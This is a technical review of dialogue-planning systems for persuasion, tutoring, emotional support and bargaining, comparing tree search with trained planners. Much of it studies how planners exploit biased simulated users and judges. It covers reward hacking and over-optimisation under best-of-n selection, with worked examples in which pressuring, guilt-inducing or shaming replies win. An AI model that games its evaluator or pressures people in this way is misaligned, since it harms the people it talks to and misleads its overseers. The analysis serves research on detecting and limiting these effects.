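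The network also supplies the search with prior probabilities, which GDP-Zero gets from repeated prompting. As the network improves, the search starts from better guesses and can produce better training examples. AlphaZero, which mastered Go, chess and shogi by playing against itself, used a similar loop. Good priors were especially important in tutoring, where search succeeded in 97% of cases with the network's priors and 75% with ChatGPT's. In emotional support, both versions succeeded in at least 97% of cases.

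### When DPDP calls the search

When the planner is in use, a simple rule, or gate, decides whether to search. It takes the network's two highest probabilities and calculates the gap between them:

δ = p₁ − p₂

If the gap between the network's two highest probabilities is larger than a threshold, η, the system uses the network's first choice. Otherwise it runs a tree search. Suppose the threshold is 0.10. If the network gives a question a probability of 0.62 and its next choice 0.15, the gap is 0.47 and the system asks the question immediately. If the top two acts have probabilities of 0.31 and 0.28, the gap is 0.03 and the system searches.

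He and colleagues set the threshold from the gaps seen so far. To search on about 20% of turns, they use the 20th percentile, so the smallest fifth of the gaps trigger a search. The actual search rate only approximates the target. In emotional support, targets of 25%, 50% and 75% produced rates of 22%, 47% and 68%. In their simulated tests, a turn planned by the network needs three calls to a language model, one each for the system's words, the user's reply and the judge. A turn planned by search may need up to 30.

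A small gap shows that the network doesn't clearly favour one act, not that it is likely to make a mistake. If reassurance and a suggestion would both help, their probabilities may be close, and the system will run a search to make a choice that hardly matters. The network can also give a high probability to a bad act because training repeatedly rewarded that act, and the gate then skips the search. The percentile rule also keeps the share of turns that get a search roughly fixed, whether the network performs well on nearly all turns or on very few.

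### Errors that pass from the search to the network

A network trained on search results can learn the search's errors. Suppose that reassurance is really worth 0.3 to a certain kind of patient and a suggestion is worth 0.5, but the simulated patient and the judge overrate reassurance by 0.3. The search will tend to value reassurance at 0.6 and choose it. The judge then scores the conversation too highly, which reinforces the choice, and the network learns to reassure. It will then reassure real patients of this kind too, even though it no longer runs the simulation.

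Learning from hundreds of conversations can average out occasional odd replies, as open-loop search does on a smaller scale. It can't remove an error that always favours the same act, and more training reinforces it. The same applies to the counselling models from the previous section that learn from replies selected by search.

In their work on DPDP, He and colleagues found a consistent error of this kind in their judge, which misjudged the patient's state and ended some conversations too early. With search at every turn, DPDP "solved" a patient's problem in an average of only 2.13 turns, which they call clearly unrealistic. They acknowledge that the same bias affects the rewards used in training and say that PPDPP has similar problems.

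It is harder to tell how much of this error reached the network. Working alone, the network averaged 3.97 turns per conversation after the first stage of training and 3.61 after learning from the search. This brought it closer to the search's very short conversations, which could be because it inherited the error or because it gave better support. Human annotators preferred the fully trained network to PPDPP overall. They found that it gave more advice and PPDPP more comfort, so people as well as the judge could see at least some of the difference.

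### Trained planners since 2024

Later researchers have changed the simulated user, removed it, or trained the wording along with the act. TRIP (Zhang et al., 2024) trains its planner with a more varied set of simulated users. Wang and colleagues report that UDP, from 2025, builds a portrait of each user during the conversation and prioritizes difficult cases in training.

*Simulation-Free Hierarchical Latent Policy Planning for Proactive Dialogues* introduces LDPP, a planner that learns from recorded conversations without a simulated user. The paper argues that ChatGPT's flat style is a poor substitute for the variety of real people. LDPP also uses no fixed list of acts. It compresses each recorded reply into a mixture of learned numerical patterns, then tests whether a language model can reconstruct the reply from that mixture and the preceding conversation. A planning network then learns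 to predict this mixture from the conversation alone, and offline reinforcement learning gives more weight to replies that did better than expected.

LDPP still depends on an AI judge, ChatGPT, to score every turn. Learning from records also limits what the planner can discover, since the records don't show how people would have responded to moves nobody made. The planner's patterns can combine several strategies in one reply, but they have no names, so an auditor couldn't simply count how often it chose an emotion appeal.

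Newer planners give language models a larger part in choosing the move. In DialogXpert (2026), a language model proposes candidate acts and a trained network picks the one with the highest estimated value. PRINCIPLES (2025) instead uses simulated conversations to build a store of reusable strategies that the system can consult.

Choosing only the act may help less as language models improve. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Proactive Dialogue Policy Optimization via Cognitive-State Transition*, reran PPDPP with GPT-5.5 writing the replies, and it scored about the same as GPT-5.5 with no planner. Their own system, CSTPO, trains a single language model, Qwen3-14B, both to choose a strategy and to write the reply.

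CSTPO separates the credit for these two decisions. It returns to a saved point in a simulated conversation, tries two strategies with two wordings of each, and plays all four versions to the end. For a given strategy and wording, the credit divides as follows:

Q − V = (U − V) + (Q − U)

V is the expected result before the model chooses a strategy, U is the expected result after it chooses one, and Q is the expected result after it also chooses the words. The first bracket is the credit for the strategy, and the second is the credit for the wording.

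Suppose the expected chance of a donation is 0.45 before the persuader speaks. The model tries an emotion appeal in two wordings, and only the first leads to a donation. The average result for the appeal is 0.5, so the strategy gets 0.5 − 0.45 = 0.05 in credit. If U is also 0.5, the successful wording gets 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. Nearly all the credit therefore goes to the wording. PPDPP can't separate the two because it learns only about acts.

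This lets training directly affect how forceful a sentence is, much as response selection does in GDP-Zero. CSTPO's reward for persuasion partly guards against pressure, because it counts a promise to donate only if the promise is voluntary and still stands at the end. This safeguard depends on the AI judge recognising when pressure has made a promise less than voluntary.

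## Which kind of planner scores better with simulated users?

Search planners usually reach the goal more often than trained planners when a language model plays the other person. In bargaining, however, DPDP's search made more deals than its trained network but at worse prices. The published experiments differ in so many ways that it is hard to attribute any single result to search.

The table below gives success rates, with the average number of turns in brackets. The PPDPP row comes from Deng and colleagues, the DPDP rows from He and colleagues, and the NRPA-GD rows from Wang and colleagues. NRPA-GD runs up to ten rollouts per decision at level 1 and up to a hundred at level 2.

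| Planner | ESConv | CIMA | CraigslistBargain | Sale-to-list ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, no planner | 76.9% (5.10) | 69.0% (3.89) | 38.3% (6.47) | 0.159 |
| PPDPP (trained) | 84.6% (4.56) | 84.1% (3.03) | 61.2% (5.62) | 0.338 |
| DPDP, network alone (trained) | 90.0% (3.61) | 94.7% (2.24) | 74.5% (5.03) | 0.411 |
| DPDP, search alone | 99.2% (2.13) | 97.3% (2.49) | 97.3% (2.78) | 0.273 |
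| NRPA-GD, level 1 | 100% (3.85) | 100% (1.08) | 100% (3.11) | 0.637 |
| NRPA-GD, level 2 | 100% (3.65) | 100% (1.03) | 100% (2.61) | 0.516 |

In emotional support, DPDP's search succeeded with 129 of the 130 simulated patients, its network with 117, and PPDPP with 110. The gap between the search and the network is too large to be due to luck in the choice of cases, but the gap between the network and PPDPP could be.

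In tutoring, the search succeeded with 110 of 113 simulated students and the network with 107. Even this small lead depends on the trained network's priors, because the search did worse than PPDPP when it used ChatGPT's. Searching on half the turns instead of all of them made little difference. It succeeded with 111 students, and the average dialogue length differed by about a fifth of a turn. He and colleagues report this as an improvement and attribute the difference to "overthinking".

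NRPA-GD uses no trained priors, yet it succeeded with every simulated student. At level 2, its average of 1.03 turns means at least 97% of the students translated correctly after the tutor's first message. This test is too easy to distinguish one good planner from another, and the near-perfect scores may mean the planner is exploiting the simulator.

### More deals or better prices

A failed negotiation counts as 0 in the sale-to-list ratio, so the average in the table depends on both how often the buyer makes a deal and how good the deals are. Dividing the average by the success rate gives the average ratio for completed deals alone. The next table shows that ratio and the corresponding price for the television from CraigslistBargain, which the seller lists at $275 and the buyer hopes to get for $192.

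| Buyer | Deals in 188 cases | Ratio per completed deal | Equivalent price |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPDPP, imitation only | 125 | 0.34 | $247 |
| PPDPP, after reinforcement learning | 115 | 0.55 | $229 |
| DPDP, network alone | 140 | 0.55 | $229 |
| DPDP, search alone | 183 | 0.28 | $252 |
| NRPA-GD, level 1 | 188 | 0.64 | $222 |
| NRPA-GD, level 2 | 188 | 0.52 | $232 |

Reinforcement learning made PPDPP bargain harder as the buyer. It raised the overall sale-to-list ratio from 0.228 to 0.338 and cut the share of negotiations that ended in a deal from 66.5% to 61.2%. Deng and colleagues expected fewer deals, since a seller becomes less willing to agree as the buyer pushes for more. The imitation stage had little effect on the final result, since a version trained by reinforcement learning alone reached a deal in 62.2% of negotiations, with a ratio of 0.335.

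DPDP's network has a higher overall ratio than PPDPP only because it completes 25 more deals. The deals it completes are no better than PPDPP's.

DPDP's search closed nearly every deal, but on poor terms, the opposite of PPDPP's reinforcement learning. He et al. describe the search as more prone to compromise. They suggest that it ends a negotiation as soon as the result passes a preset threshold, whereas training steers the network towards more profitable negotiations. A short search might also favour quick agreement because an immediate deal has a known value, while the search may stop before it reaches the better deal that holding out would bring. He et al. did not test either explanation.

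The buyer paid more even when DPDP searched on only 22% of turns. The ratio per completed deal dropped from 0.55 to 0.37, equivalent to a rise in the television's price from $229 to $244. The ratio was 0.33 with search on 51% of turns and 0.28 with search on all of them.

Which of DPDP's planners is better for the buyer depends on how bad it is to end without a deal. The published ratio counts failure as paying the full listed price, and by that measure the network scores better. A buyer who needs a television might consider failure much worse. The search would score better if failing were as bad as paying about $50 more than the listed price.

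NRPA-GD closes every deal and gets better prices than DPDP's search, so weak bargaining is a feature of DPDP's design and not of search in general. It is less clear why NRPA-GD gets better prices. Wang and colleagues credit its focus on "high-return dialogues", but the reward they describe depends only on success and the number of turns, so more search should produce faster deals without necessarily improving the price. This happened with ChatGPT, where moving from level 1 to level 2 shortened the negotiations and lowered the ratio from 0.64 to 0.52. With GPT-4o-mini, the ratio rose from 0.63 to 0.64. The good prices may therefore come from the language model's offers, or from a simulated seller that readily accepts them.

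### Single replies and running times

A second kind of test compares individual replies. Yu and colleagues took 154 turns from 20 PersuasionForGood conversations and generated two replies for each, one planned by GDP-Zero and one written by ChatGPT without planning. ChatGPT then chose the more persuasive reply by a majority of five votes. A win rate of 50% would mean that planning made no difference.

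Wang and colleagues repeated this test with GPT-4o-mini writing the replies and GPT-3.5 judging them, and added a version for emotional support.

| Planner | PersuasionForGood: win rate | Time | ESConv: win rate | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP-Zero, 50 iterations | 58.66% | 636 s | 52.00% | 431 s |
| NRPA-GD, level 1 | 68.61% | 239 s | 63.40% | 287 s |
| NRPA-GD, level 2 | 77.49% | 1,039 s | 74.50% | 1,033 s |

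In Wang and colleagues' comparison, level 1 of NRPA-GD beat GDP-Zero on both win rate and speed, but they ran GDP-Zero at its slowest setting, 50 iterations. In the original GDP-Zero experiments, that setting won 59.32% of comparisons and took 740 seconds, while a version with ten iterations and a higher starting value for untried acts won 57.79% and took 36 seconds. The difference in win rates is within the variation between runs. Level 1 of NRPA-GD would still have a higher win rate than this faster version but would take more than six times as long.

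When Yu and colleagues tested GDP-Zero with people, participants had to wait 36 seconds for each reply. If Wang and colleagues measured time in the same way, a reply from level 2 takes about 17 minutes, which is far too long for a live conversation.

A trained planner does most of this computation in advance. Training DPDP's network for emotional support took He and colleagues about seven hours, using one consumer graphics card and calls to ChatGPT. NRPA-GD at level 1 would take the same time to plan about 90 replies. The comparison is rough because the two systems ran on different equipment, but any service with more than a few users would quickly exceed 90 replies.

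GDP-Zero's 52% for emotional support is surprisingly low, given that DPDP's version of the same search succeeded with 99% of simulated patients. The two tests used different backbone models, and small improvements in each reply could add up over a conversation. Much of DPDP's score may also come from the simulated patient and from the judge, which He and colleagues found was ending conversations too early.

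### Flaws in the judge

Yu and colleagues found two biases in their ChatGPT judge. One was towards the reply labelled A, which it chose 95.45% of the time when replies A and B were identical. They therefore randomised the order in all their comparisons. This stops the bias from favouring one planner, but it also pulls every win rate towards 50%. For example, if the judge chose by position in half of all comparisons, a planner whose replies deserved to win 70% of the time would win only 60%.

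Taking the majority of five votes doesn't remove position bias, because all five votes share it. Wang and colleagues describe the voting but don't mention swapping the order of the replies. They built their system on GDP-Zero's code, so they may have inherited the swap. If they didn't, the position of each reply could account for a large part of their results.

The judge also tended to prefer longer replies. The correlation between a reply's word count and the judge's preference was 0.29, so length accounts for about 8% of the variation in preference. Yu and colleagues argue that this isn't necessarily an error, since a good logical appeal may need more words. Still, a planner could gain a few points by choosing acts that lead to longer replies.

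The same judge preferred ChatGPT's replies without planning to those of the human persuaders in 89% of comparisons. With GDP-Zero's planning, the figure rose to 91% at best. Yu and colleagues say ChatGPT may favour its own writing, which would leave little room for planning to raise the figure.

Planning may help more after a negative reaction. GDP-Zero's replies won 71% of comparisons when the persuadee had just reacted negatively and 59% when the reaction had been positive. Yu and colleagues suggest that looking ahead helps the persuader answer all of a reluctant person's concerns.

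### Differences between the experiments

Few of the scores in the main table come from the same experiment. He et al. took PPDPP's results from the earlier paper, and Wang et al. printed both PPDPP's and DPDP's results alongside their own. The copied figures match the originals, but rerunning a planner with a different version of ChatGPT could change its score. In *UP-NRPA*, Wang et al. still include scores from 2023 for several prompting methods, with a dash in place of the backbone model's name.

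The models are also old or small. Deng and colleagues and He and colleagues used a June 2023 version of GPT-3.5, and the newest model in the NRPA-GD experiments is Qwen3-0.6B, which is very small. A stronger model may need less help from a planner. As noted earlier, PPDPP gave no clear benefit when GPT-5.5 wrote the replies.

Changing the backbone model can change the test as well as the planner. When Wang and colleagues ran NRPA-GD with Qwen3-0.6B, simulated students needed an average of 1.08 turns at level 2, compared with 1.76 with the much more capable GPT-4o-mini. The smaller model is unlikely to be a better teacher. Since the backbone also simulates the student, Qwen's student may produce the right answer, or something the judge accepts, more readily. In emotional support, the same small model could not complete the task within the turn limit.

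The papers may also define success differently, so identical conversations could produce different success rates. Deng and colleagues count a patient who feels better as a success. He and colleagues used a stricter scale in training, and if they also used it in their tests, success was harder to achieve. Wang and colleagues end a simulation when the patient's problem is "solved".

The search planners also used far more computation per reply than the trained ones. A fairer comparison would give the trained planner a similar amount, perhaps by letting it generate many replies and send the best one. The published results do not show how much of the difference in scores would remain.

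Perhaps the most serious problem is that a search planner can run its search with the same model that is used to test it. In DPDP, the same version of ChatGPT plays the patient during the search and in the test. He and colleagues kept PPDPP's settings, under which the role-playing models always give their most likely reply. If these settings also apply inside the search, the patient's reply to a message there will usually be exactly the same as in the test. The planner could therefore try several acts in the search, compare the replies and send whichever message worked.

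NRPA-GD could benefit even more if the simulated user's replies are repeatable. Wang and colleagues took their settings from DPDP and GDP-Zero. Their planner keeps the best complete conversation it finds, so it could repeat the same sequence of acts in the test and probably get much the same conversation. A success rate of 100% would then show that at least one rollout had succeeded in each case, which is much easier than persuading or helping a person whose replies the planner has not seen.

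PPDPP and DPDP's network are also trained with the same model that is later used to test them, so their scores probably overstate how well they would do in real conversations. However, they train on patients outside the 130 in the test set and have to apply what they learned to new cases, whereas the search can practise on the test patient. Using different models for the search and the test would show how much this matters.

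None of the human evaluations compares a search planner directly with a trained one, so they do not settle the question either. Deng and colleagues asked annotators to compare PPDPP with prompting methods, and the annotators preferred PPDPP overall. In bargaining, they preferred it to one method by 62% to 4%. He and colleagues compared DPDP's network with PPDPP, and Wang and colleagues compared the two levels of NRPA-GD. The human study of GDP-Zero compared it with ChatGPT without a planner and with a planner based on expert rules.

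### Comparisons from 2026

Recent papers address some of these problems, but there still seems to be no matched comparison of tree search and a trained planner on a current model.

*METRO* (2026) reimplements PPDPP and several other systems instead of copying their scores, and adapts PPDPP to PersuasionForGood. *Stop Training Against Soft Users* (2026) gives each method the same backbone models, simulated users, turn limits and judges. It introduces MASP, which alternates between training the planner and training the simulated user as its adversary. MASP does better than both imitation alone and the same planning system without adversarial training. Neither alternative uses tree search, so the result is stronger evidence about how to train a planner than about whether to train one.

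That paper also reports a very low success rate for one of the untrained planners in bargaining, even against an easy seller. The planner used a fixed, hand-written strategy for closing a deal that didn't fit the way the simulated seller made concessions. A planner's score therefore depends partly on how well its strategy happens to fit the simulator.

On emotional support, *Stop Training Against Soft Users* treats MASP's near-perfect success rate with caution because the usual scoring counts a patient who feels only somewhat better as a success. Ma and colleagues instead use a judge that rates the improvement in the patient's mood and the feasibility of the patient's plan of action from 0 to 4 each, and they divide the total by 8. A patient who gets a 2 for mood but has no workable plan scores 0.25, while the usual scoring could count the same conversation as a complete success.

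*DiPS* (2026) tests a learned selector that chooses which of several persuasion policies to use when talking to a simulated resident. The selector succeeded in 92% of conversations, compared with 88% for a language model given no examples and 78% for a system that retrieved relevant material. These results come from an improved simulation, and the paper warns that simulated people who don't keep resisting, or who respond the same way to every strategy, can hide the benefits of a planner that adapts. The same weakness could affect the older benchmarks, where a simulated patient often feels better after two or three replies whichever planner is used.

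## Why might search exploit a simulator more than a trained planner does?

A planner exploits its simulator when it chooses moves that score well only because the simulated user or the judge is wrong about people. Some of the near-perfect scores of search planners may come from such moves. The argument that search is more prone to this than a trained planner has three premises:

1. The simulator consistently overrates some moves.
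2. Search picks the move with the highest simulated score, and more simulation makes it pick that move more reliably.
3. Search evaluates each conversation separately, so it can exploit an error that affects only a few of them. A trained network learns one policy from many conversations, so rare errors influence it less.

A simulator can also underrate moves. If a simulated patient reacts worse to appeals to guilt than a real one would, search will avoid them. Because search picks overrated moves and passes over underrated ones, even random errors lead to some exploitation. But the overrated moves need not be coercive, and only experiments can show whether they are.

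### Random and systematic error

Random error varies from one simulation to the next, for example when a simulated persuadee happens to reply warmly. Systematic error goes in the same direction every time, for example when the simulated persuadee gives in to guilt more readily than people do.

In this invented example, an honest act is really worth 0.30 and the simulator scores it at 0.30 on average. A pressuring act is really worth 0.10, but the simulator scores it at 0.40. Individual evaluations vary around these averages with a standard deviation of 0.5. If the search evaluates each act n times and picks the higher average, the chance that it picks the pressuring act is

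Φ(0.10 / (0.5 × √(2/n)))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The table compares this with a simulator that is just as noisy but scores the pressuring act correctly, at 0.10.

| Evaluations per act | Pressuring act wins, correct simulator | Pressuring act wins, biased simulator | Average real value of the choice, biased simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 26% | 62% | 0.18 |
| 50 | 2% | 84% | 0.13 |
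| 500 | Almost never | 99.9% | 0.10 |

More search removes mistakes when the simulator is correct, but when the simulator is biased, it removes the chance errors that sometimes led the planner to the honest act. Choosing between the two acts by coin toss would give an average real value of 0.20, which is better than any of the three searches.

Random error alone can also inflate the winning score. Suppose seven acts are all worth 0.30 and the search evaluates each once. The highest score will average about 0.98, because the winner is usually an act whose score came out too high by chance. With 50 evaluations per act, it will average 0.40. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares this effect to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder tends to be someone who overestimated the item's value. The inflated score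 does no harm in this example, since all seven acts are equally good.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula for this. If the score is the real value plus independent noise, and both follow a normal distribution, the share of any extra score that is real is

variance of real value / (variance of real value + variance of noise)

If the noise in the scores has the same variance as the replies' real value, choosing a reply that scores one point higher gains half a point of real value on average. Under these assumptions, noise makes further optimisation less effective but not harmful, so a fall in real value indicates some other kind of error.

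A practical objection is that existing searches are often too short for systematic error to matter much. GDP-Zero often evaluates an act only once or twice. If each act in the example were evaluated once, search would choose the pressuring act 56% of the time with the biased simulator and 39% with the correct one. Most of those bad choices would therefore happen even with the correct simulator, because of noise.

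Yu and colleagues found that longer searches scored better. ChatGPT preferred GDP-Zero's replies to unplanned ones in 51% of comparisons after five iterations, 53% after 20 and 59% after 50. However, ChatGPT both simulated the user and judged the replies, so the increase could reflect less noise, more exploitation of the simulator, or both. GDP-Zero's win rate against human-written replies did not rise steadily.

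### Errors in some conversations or in all of them

Now suppose that the simulator overrates pressure in only 20% of conversations, perhaps those in which the other person mentions being lonely. In the rest, it correctly scores the pressuring act at 0.10. A network that can't tell these conversations apart learns from the average score for pressure:

0.2 × 0.40 + 0.8 × 0.10 = 0.16

This is below the honest act's 0.30, so the network always chooses the honest act. A thorough search compares the two acts afresh in each conversation and picks the pressuring act whenever the simulator overrates it. The search would score 0.32 in a simulated test but only 0.26 with real people, while the network would score 0.30 in both.

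The comparison changes as the error becomes more common:

| Conversations with the error | Average simulated score for pressure | Network's choice | Real value, network | Real value, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.16 | Always honest | 0.30 | 0.26 |
| 60% | 0.28 | Always honest | 0.30 | 0.18 |
| 80% | 0.34 | Always pressuring | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| 100% | 0.40 | Always pressuring | 0.10 | 0.10 |

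Once the error affects more than two-thirds of conversations, the network learns to apply pressure in all of them, including those where the simulator would have scored pressure correctly. Search then does better because it applies no pressure in those conversations. Search is therefore worse when the error is local, the network can be worse when it is widespread, and the two are equally bad when it affects every conversation.

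The table assumes search has removed all the noise. If 20% of conversations have the error and the search evaluates each act five times, it applies pressure in 34% of conversations, mostly because of noise. This falls to 19% with 50 evaluations and rises to 20% with 500. The best number in this example is about 70 evaluations per act, because more search mainly corrects noise up to that point and mainly exploits the error after it.

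How far a trained network averages out the simulator's local errors depends on which conversations it can tell apart. PPDPP's network reads the whole transcript, so if the conversations where the simulator overrates pressure share a visible sign, such as the word "lonely", the network could learn to apply pressure only in those. It would then exploit the error as the search does, though it would need enough examples to learn the pattern.

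The task matters too. Deng and colleagues point out that emotional support involves varied problems that need different sequences of strategies, whereas every tutoring case is the same type of translation exercise. An error in the simulated student is therefore likely to recur in nearly every case, so a trained planner would learn to exploit it, while an error in the simulated patient may appear only with certain problems.

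Deng and colleagues also criticise earlier methods that refine a strategy by repeatedly simulating a single case, because the result doesn't transfer to new cases. The lack of transfer also limits the harm from simulator errors, because a bad strategy found by search affects only one conversation, while one learned by a trained network affects everyone who uses it.

### The amount of simulation

Another objection is that training runs far more simulated conversations than a single search does. PPDPP's 1,000 conversations contain up to 8,000 choices, or about 1,000 for each of the eight emotional support acts. In the first worked example, 500 evaluations per act were enough for a universal error to decide almost every choice. Training is therefore long enough for the policy to learn such an error, but GDP-Zero's ten iterations per turn are often too few for the search to find it.

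PPDPP has 1,040 training cases for emotional support, so it holds about one conversation per simulated patient. Search concentrates its simulations on one person. Over eight turns, NRPA-GD at level 2 could run up to 800 rollouts for that person, nearly as many conversations as PPDPP uses in all its training. Training is therefore better suited to finding simulator errors common to many people, and a long search to finding errors specific to one.

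### How the prior restrains search

GDP-Zero's search also favours acts that the backbone model proposed before any simulation. GDP-Zero shares AlphaZero's rule for exploring moves, and *Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization* (2020) shows that AlphaZero's search approximately solves a different problem from maximising the score alone. *Accelerating Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Optimized Posterior Policies* (2026) describes the objective as the estimated reward minus a penalty for diverging from the prior, which in GDP-Zero comes from the backbone model. The search's visit counts match the solution to this problem only as the number of simulations approaches infinity.

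The penalty becomes weaker as the search gets longer. If an act has received a share π of the N visits so far, its exploration bonus is roughly

c × P / (π × √N)

where P is the act's prior and c is the exploration constant. A hundred times as many iterations therefore reduce the influence of the prior to a tenth.

Suppose the backbone model gives the honest act a 90% prior and the pressuring act 10%, and every evaluation returns exactly 0.30 for the honest act and 0.40 for the pressuring one. With c at 1, the pressuring act overtakes the honest one in visits only after about 250 iterations. With the settings Yu and colleagues used with people, ten iterations and a starting value of 0.25, the search would never try the pressuring act. The short search is safe here because it barely departs from what the backbone model would have done.

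This protection depends on the backbone model proposing honest moves more often than pressuring ones. If the model had proposed pressure 90% of the time, the prior would favour the pressuring act from the start. In GDP-Zero, the same model simulates the user, so if it wrongly predicts that guilt works, the error could raise both the prior and the simulated score for guilt-inducing acts. NRPA-GD has no such prior, since it begins with random acts.

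PPDPP's training rule doesn't penalise the network for moving away from the human choices it first imitated. Adding such a penalty might not help much. When Gao and colleagues added one to reinforcement learning, the model stopped changing sooner but reached no higher real quality at a given distance from its starting point. They compare the effect to ending training early and warn that the result may depend on their settings.

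### Averages, best wordings and best sequences

Search planners use different rules to turn simulated scores into a decision. The three rules described earlier rank as follows, from least to most exposed to overestimation.

| Rule | Effect of a lucky reply | Effect of consistent overrating |
|---|---|---|
| Most-visited act (GDP-Zero) | Small, because later simulations bring the average down | The act eventually wins, though a low prior can delay this |
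| Best-scoring wording (GDP-Zero) | Moderate, because it takes the highest of up to three averages | Can select a pressuring sentence, but not a different act |
| Best-scoring sequence (NRPA-GD) | Large, because failures never lower the stored score | Any overrated sequence it finds can become the model for later rollouts |

This ranking follows from how the rules work, and neither planner's paper measures it. GDP-Zero's open-loop search adds more averaging, which also reduces the effect of lucky replies but not of a consistent bias.

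GDP-Zero's response selection picks the wording with the highest score, based on very few simulations. If three wordings are equally good and each has one evaluation with a standard deviation of 0.5, the winner's score will be about 0.42 too high on average. The excess shrinks with more evaluations per wording.

Under Wang and colleagues' rule, a single success can be enough to store a sequence of acts. A sequence that works only 10% of the time has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries, and is almost certain to in 100. NRPA-GD isn't designed to repeat one sequence that many times, but it tries many sequences, and any of them can succeed once by luck.

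In PPDPP's training, every simulated conversation changes the network in proportion to that conversation's return. No step keeps only the best result, so a lucky success counts once alongside all the failures.

### How far best-of-n selection can go

The simplest form of selection is best-of-n, which generates n replies, scores each with a reward model and sends the highest-scoring one. GDP-Zero chooses its wording in much the same way, with n at most 3. NRPA-GD resembles best-of-n over whole conversations, although it adjusts its probabilities between rollouts.

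Researchers measure how far selection changes a model's behaviour using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For each selected reply, this takes the logarithm of how many times more likely the selection has made it, then averages over the selected replies. For best-of-n, the divergence is at most

log n − (n − 1)/n

using natural logarithms. The bound is 0.43 for n = 3, 1.40 for n = 10 and 2.93 for n = 50. On this measure, best-of-10 makes a typical selected reply at most about four times as likely as before, and best-of-50 about 19 times.

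Gao and colleagues use the formula as an exact value, but *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) shows it is an upper bound. If the language model always wrote the same reply, all n candidates would be identical and the divergence would be zero. The bound is also loose for dialogue acts. With seven equally likely acts, even a planner that always chose the same one would have a divergence of only log 7, or 1.95.

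Even a small divergence can do harm. Suppose 1% of a model's replies shame the reader and the judge always scores these highest. Best-of-n will then send a shaming reply whenever one appears among the candidates, which happens about 10% of the time with ten candidates and about 39% of the time with 50.

### Selection and training in Gao and colleagues' experiments

Gao and colleagues ran an early comparison of best-of-n and reinforcement learning against the same flawed rewards, using single replies to written instructions. Because human ratings are expensive, a "gold" reward model with six billion parameters stood in for people. It labeled 100,000 pairs of replies, and the researchers trained smaller "proxy" reward models on most of those labels. They then improved a language model's replies against each proxy with one method or the other, checking the gold score as they went.

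With both methods, the gold score first rose and then fell while the proxy score kept rising. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, these formulas fit the gold score:

- Best-of-n: d × (α − β × d)
- Reinforcement learning: d × (α − β × log d)

α describes the initial improvement, and β how quickly the proxy's errors undo it. The values differ between methods and proxies. For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α / 2β. Gao and colleagues worked out its formula from selections of up to 1,000 replies, and it then correctly predicted results for up to 60,000.

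Reinforcement learning moved much further from the original model, measured by KL divergence, both to reach the same gold score and before that score declined. This does not show that reinforcement learning was safer. As Gao and colleagues point out, training can change a model in many ways that affect neither the proxy score nor the gold score, so KL divergence is a poor basis for comparing the two methods.

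When reinforcement learning and best-of-n were compared at equal proxy scores, their curves were much more alike. Reinforcement learning started with a larger gap between the proxy and gold scores but reached a higher peak gold score. This modestly supports the view that selecting replies at the time of use exploits a reward model more than training does, and it is also evidence that both methods exploit it.

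Larger proxy models and more labels made over-optimisation less severe. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies were barely better than chance. A language model with six billion parameters was no more prone to over-optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, although it had less to gain from the reward.

These results all come from one experimental setting and an artificial standard of quality. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. It measured quality using GPT-4's judgments.

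### Why rare errors matter, and how to select more cautiously

More recent work explains why a reward model that is accurate on average can fail under selection. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove a limit on how much worse best-of-n can be than a good alternative policy. Leaving out constants and a logarithm, the limit is

C/N + √(N × ε²)

N is the number of candidates. C is larger when the language model seldom writes the kinds of replies that the better policy would. ε² is the reward model's mean squared error on the language model's ordinary replies. As N increases, the first term falls because good replies are more likely to appear, but the second term rises because seriously overrated replies are too. Huang and colleagues also construct cases where the loss does grow this way.

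Suppose scores run from 0 to 1, and the reward model is perfect except on one reply in 500, which it scores 1 when the real value is 0. Its mean squared error is only 0.002. Best-of-10 will sample an overrated reply 2% of the time, best-of-50 about 10% and best-of-500 about 63%. An accuracy check on ordinary replies could easily miss an error that a large search finds more often than not.

Khalaf and colleagues prove that under fairly broad conditions, the real reward from best-of-n has at most one turning point as n increases. It can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. They suggest "hedging", which means stopping at the best n or choosing among the candidates at random with higher-scoring ones favoured. Their method finds the best setting by comparing the reward model's scores with real ones for a sample of replies. To use it, a developer of a persuasive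 system would need reliable data on how people respond, which the simulator was meant to replace.

Another approach is pessimism, which assumes that an uncertain score is probably too high. Huang and colleagues' version draws a reply at random, using weights that rise with each reply's score above a threshold. The parameter β limits how much more likely any reply can become. If β is 0.1 and scores run from 0 to 1, the limit is roughly a factor of ten, so the overrated reply in the example would keep a probability of about 2% however many candidates there were. Their guarantee of quality therefore doesn't weaken as the number of candidates increases.

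In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) lower the scores of unusual replies. They train a small network on ordinary replies to predict the reward model's internal features. When the network predicts poorly, the reply is probably unlike those it has seen, so they subtract a penalty from the reply's score. They tested this on reasoning problems with known answers, using the small language model Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and up to 512 candidate replies.

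| Test | Reward model alone: best accuracy → at 512 candidates | With the penalty: best accuracy → at 512 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 79.3% → 71.5% | 82.6% → 81.1% |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 11.5% → 8.5% | 12.3% → 10.1% |
| BBH-Hard (mixed reasoning) | 17.3% → 1.7% | 18.5% → 11.0% |

The penalty helped on all three tests, even though the network had trained only on GSM8K. It didn't fully solve the problem on BBH-Hard, where ignoring the reward model and choosing the most typical reply worked better. That method's accuracy peaked at 22.9% and was 22.1% at 512 candidates.

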